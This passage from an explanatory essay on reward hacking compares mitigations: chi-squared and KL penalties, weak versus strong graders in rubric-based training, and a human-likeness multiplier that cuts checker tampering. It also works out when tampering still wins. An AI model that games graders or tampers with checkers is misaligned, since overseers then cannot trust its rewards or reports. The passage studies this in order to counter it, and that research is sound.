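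Penalties vary widely in how much improvement they give up. In the experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues, the chi-squared penalty kept 84% of the improvement available from training on the true reward in traffic control and 86% in glucose monitoring, but only 11% in the pandemic task. In the gridworld, the penalty beat training on the true reward, so that comparison can't be used to estimate the lost improvement. In the image-generation study *iADD* (2026), a KL penalty reduced reward hacking, but the paper's own method, which used no KL penalty, achieved higher reward at equal diversity and higher diversity at equal reward.

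Another reply is that the reward should separate exploits from good solutions, and better checking does help. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a weak and a strong grader for training on medical and science questions. The weak grader agreed with a panel of stronger models on 76% to 82% of judgments, and the strong one agreed on 92%. With the weak grader, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's scores improved much less and leveled off. The strong grader reduced the gap, but throughout training it still credited some criteria as newly met when the whole panel judged that they were not.

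A reward can also use evidence other than rarity. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) multiplies the checker's 0-or-1 reward by a second model's estimate of how likely the response is to be a human demonstration. Suppose that estimate is 0.5 for working solutions and 0.05 for tampering. At β = 0.1, the difference cuts tampering from 17% of accepted responses to 0.2%. No change of divergence could do this. But on a problem the model never solves, tampering earns 0.05 more than an honest failure. If the reference model tampers 1% of the time, tampering makes up most responses to that problem once β is below 0.011.
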